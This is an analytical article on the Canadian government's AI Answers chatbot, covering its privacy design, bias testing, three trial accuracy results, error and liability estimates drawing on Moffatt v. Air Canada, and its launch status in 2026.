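AI Answers requires no account and blocks personal information. "If you don't need personal information, don't collect personal information," Karlin said. He called this approach a "design choice" that lets people ask questions anonymously until they are ready to identify themselves, for example in an immigration application.

The chatbot blocks personal information in two stages. The first looks for patterns such as phone numbers and postal codes, and the second uses AI to catch what the first misses. In CSPS's demonstration *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), product manager Gil Côté typed in a name and phone number and asked for a call about a lost passport. The software hid the details, did not send the question to the model, and prompted him to ask again without them.

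Anonymity protects people who share too much about themselves, but it also means the chatbot cannot look into anyone's case. In one published exchange, a user with direct deposit for tax refunds kept getting old age pension cheques in the mail. The chatbot replied that the two programs don't share banking details and that the user had to sign up for direct deposit separately. That helps a user who never signed up, but not one whose form was lost by an official, which only someone with access to the file could discover. Anonymity also makes mistakes harder to correct. Each conversation has an ID, so staff can find a wrong answer later, but they cannot contact the person who received it.

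Karlin was just as cautious about collecting data on the people who tested the chatbot. He said his team could have recorded more about their gender and race but did not want "very large data sets sitting around". He warned that data collected now "may become a weapon" before long. The worry is serious because data on who is transgender, for instance, could leak or reach a hostile government.

But without such data, nobody can calculate how often the chatbot fails each group. If one user in ten belonged to a group that got accurate answers 77 percent of the time, and everyone else got them 97 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 95 percent. The team did notice that early French answers were less accurate than English ones, and that the model often invented French web addresses. It had the model draft answers in English and translate them, and by the second trial the gap had almost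 gone. The team could see this problem because it knew the language of each question, but it could miss a similar gap between racial groups.

Karlin proposed instead that communities write the test questions, so that a team with no transgender member, for instance, would not be "just making it up". The team planned to begin with federal employees who identify as Black or LGBTQ+ before moving on to the wider public. He expected Indigenous communities to differ too much for a single method to suit them all. This approach can reveal needs that developers would never think of, and it doesn't require keeping a file on ordinary users. But it is slow, and federal employees know far more than most people about how the government works. A handful of well-chosen questions also can't show how often the chatbot fails in everyday use.

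The office has since begun testing another method, which makes 15 changes to a question, one detail at a time, and compares the answers. This also avoids collecting data on users, but it can only detect bias that depends on something stated in the question. The team could go further by asking volunteers to disclose one characteristic, counting accurate and inaccurate answers by group, and then deleting the individual records. That would address most of Karlin's concern and still produce an error rate.

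### Three trials

The Canada.ca Experience Office has published results for all three trials:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18–26 June and 15–25 July 2025 | 22 October–7 November 2025 | 2 December 2025–9 January 2026 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| User sessions | 1,227 | 1,983 | Not published |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Share of questions evaluated | 13% or 45% | 35% | 36%, partly by AI |

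The first trial has two figures because the office says that experts evaluated 800 questions, or 45 percent, but later puts the share at 13 percent. The lower figure fits better with the office's overall share of 30 percent for the three trials. In the third trial, the 1,155 evaluated questions seem to include 174 that software scored by comparing them with similar ones. If so, people checked about 30 percent of the questions in that trial.

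BetaKit reported that the second trial involved "2,700 random users", but that figure is closer to the number of questions than to the 1,983 sessions. Since one person could have more than one session, the number of users was probably below 2,000.

An answer could also count as accurate without being fully correct and useful. In the second trial, only 80.5 percent of the evaluated answers met that higher standard, and about one in seven were accurate but fell short in some other way. In the third, evaluators complained most often that a link led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed.

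The rise in accuracy is encouraging, but the third trial used different pages and topics, so it isn't clear how much the chatbot improved. Positive feedback from users fell over the same period, from 88 to 77 to 65 percent. The office attributed the last figure to more complex topics. These percentages count only people who chose to respond. Most of the evaluators came from the departments whose pages the chatbot used, so they know the rules best but are not independent.

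Even so, the results are good for a first public test. *AI Answers* (2025), the Canadian Digital Service's report on the first trial, says that experts found no harmful responses and that no attempt to manipulate the system succeeded.

### Errors, liability and cost

At 95 percent accuracy, the chatbot would answer about 50,000 of a million questions wrong. If the 994 questions evaluated in the second trial were a random sample, the true figure would probably be between 36,000 and 64,000. At the third trial's error rate, it would be about 33,000. Many of these errors would be harmless, but some could make a person miss a deadline or not apply for a benefit.

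Côté said that ChatGPT scored only about 56 percent on a standard set of questions about government services, which would mean 440,000 wrong answers per million. He did not say which version his team tested, and the talk seems to date from December 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about the models available a year later. The office has not published how often people end up with a wrong answer from the website or a call centre, which would be more useful to know.

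BetaKit reported that Karlin was conscious of the risk of harmful answers, and mentioned a case against Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The page it linked to ruled this out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

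The airline's chatbot was uncomfortably similar to AI Answers, which also gives a short answer and a link. AI Answers warns users that its answers are not official advice and should be checked, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The government has a better defence, because the airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and someone asking about employment insurance is not buying anything. A court might also give weight to the warning. It is therefore unclear whether the government would be liable for a similar mistake, but the person who relied on the answer loses the money either way. If one in a hundred of those 50,000 wrong answers cost somebody as much as Moffatt lost, 500 people would lose about $325,000 in total.

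Karlin told BetaKit that the chatbot might never leave its test phase, and asked, "how much should taxpayers pay for a web navigation service?" The public evidence doesn't settle whether it is worth the cost. In the second trial, 21 percent of the people who rated an answer as helpful said it had saved them a call or a visit, but most users may not have rated anything, and the office has not published the cost per question. Demand is also uncertain. On the Contact page, the best-placed invitation attracted 2 percent of visits, and on health pages fewer than 1 in 2,000 visitors tried the chatbot.

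### The white paper's advice on chatbots

In its 2018 white paper, which Karlin very probably started, the Secretariat advised departments to treat a chatbot as an agent of the organisation, whose information "must always be accurate and up-to-date". AI Answers does well on being up to date, but no chatbot is always accurate. The drafters knew this, since they warned that a chatbot might give somebody the wrong form or deadline.

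AI Answers follows much of the other advice. Users learn that they are dealing with AI and can open a privacy notice. The drafters also said that a chatbot was no substitute for a well-designed website, and the trials exposed faults in the pages, which several departments began to fix. AI Answers is weaker on human help. The white paper recommended a clear way to transfer a conversation to a person, if one was available, and a plan for users who need emergency help. The trial reports describe links to web pages but no such transfer.

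The two differ greatly on data. The drafters suggested training chatbots on past emails, chat logs and phone transcripts, and asked whether departments could store conversations in their client records. They imagined that a chatbot would eventually fill in forms from a person's file. A general-purpose model can answer from public web pages without any of this, which made Karlin's rule against collecting unnecessary data much easier to follow in 2025 than it would have been in 2018.

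### AI Answers in 2026

The government sounded more confident within three months of Karlin's talk. On 12 February 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) published advice for departments that wanted their own chatbots. It told them that AI Answers should meet their needs in most cases, and that it expected to launch the service in the 2026–27 fiscal year, which ends in March 2027. In March, the Canada.ca Experience Office wrote that it was working towards a pilot on the main government website in 2026. It added that the prototype had been quick to build, but a safe service for millions of people a month needed a larger, more experienced team.

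The service had apparently still not launched by July, when the Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* still described the launch as expected. The Canadian Digital Service's plan for the same fiscal year, *Powering Service Delivery at Scale* (2026), does not list AI Answers among the products to be developed, perhaps only because the Experience Office plans its work separately. As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement of a full launch and no known public comment from Karlin on the chatbot since the summit.
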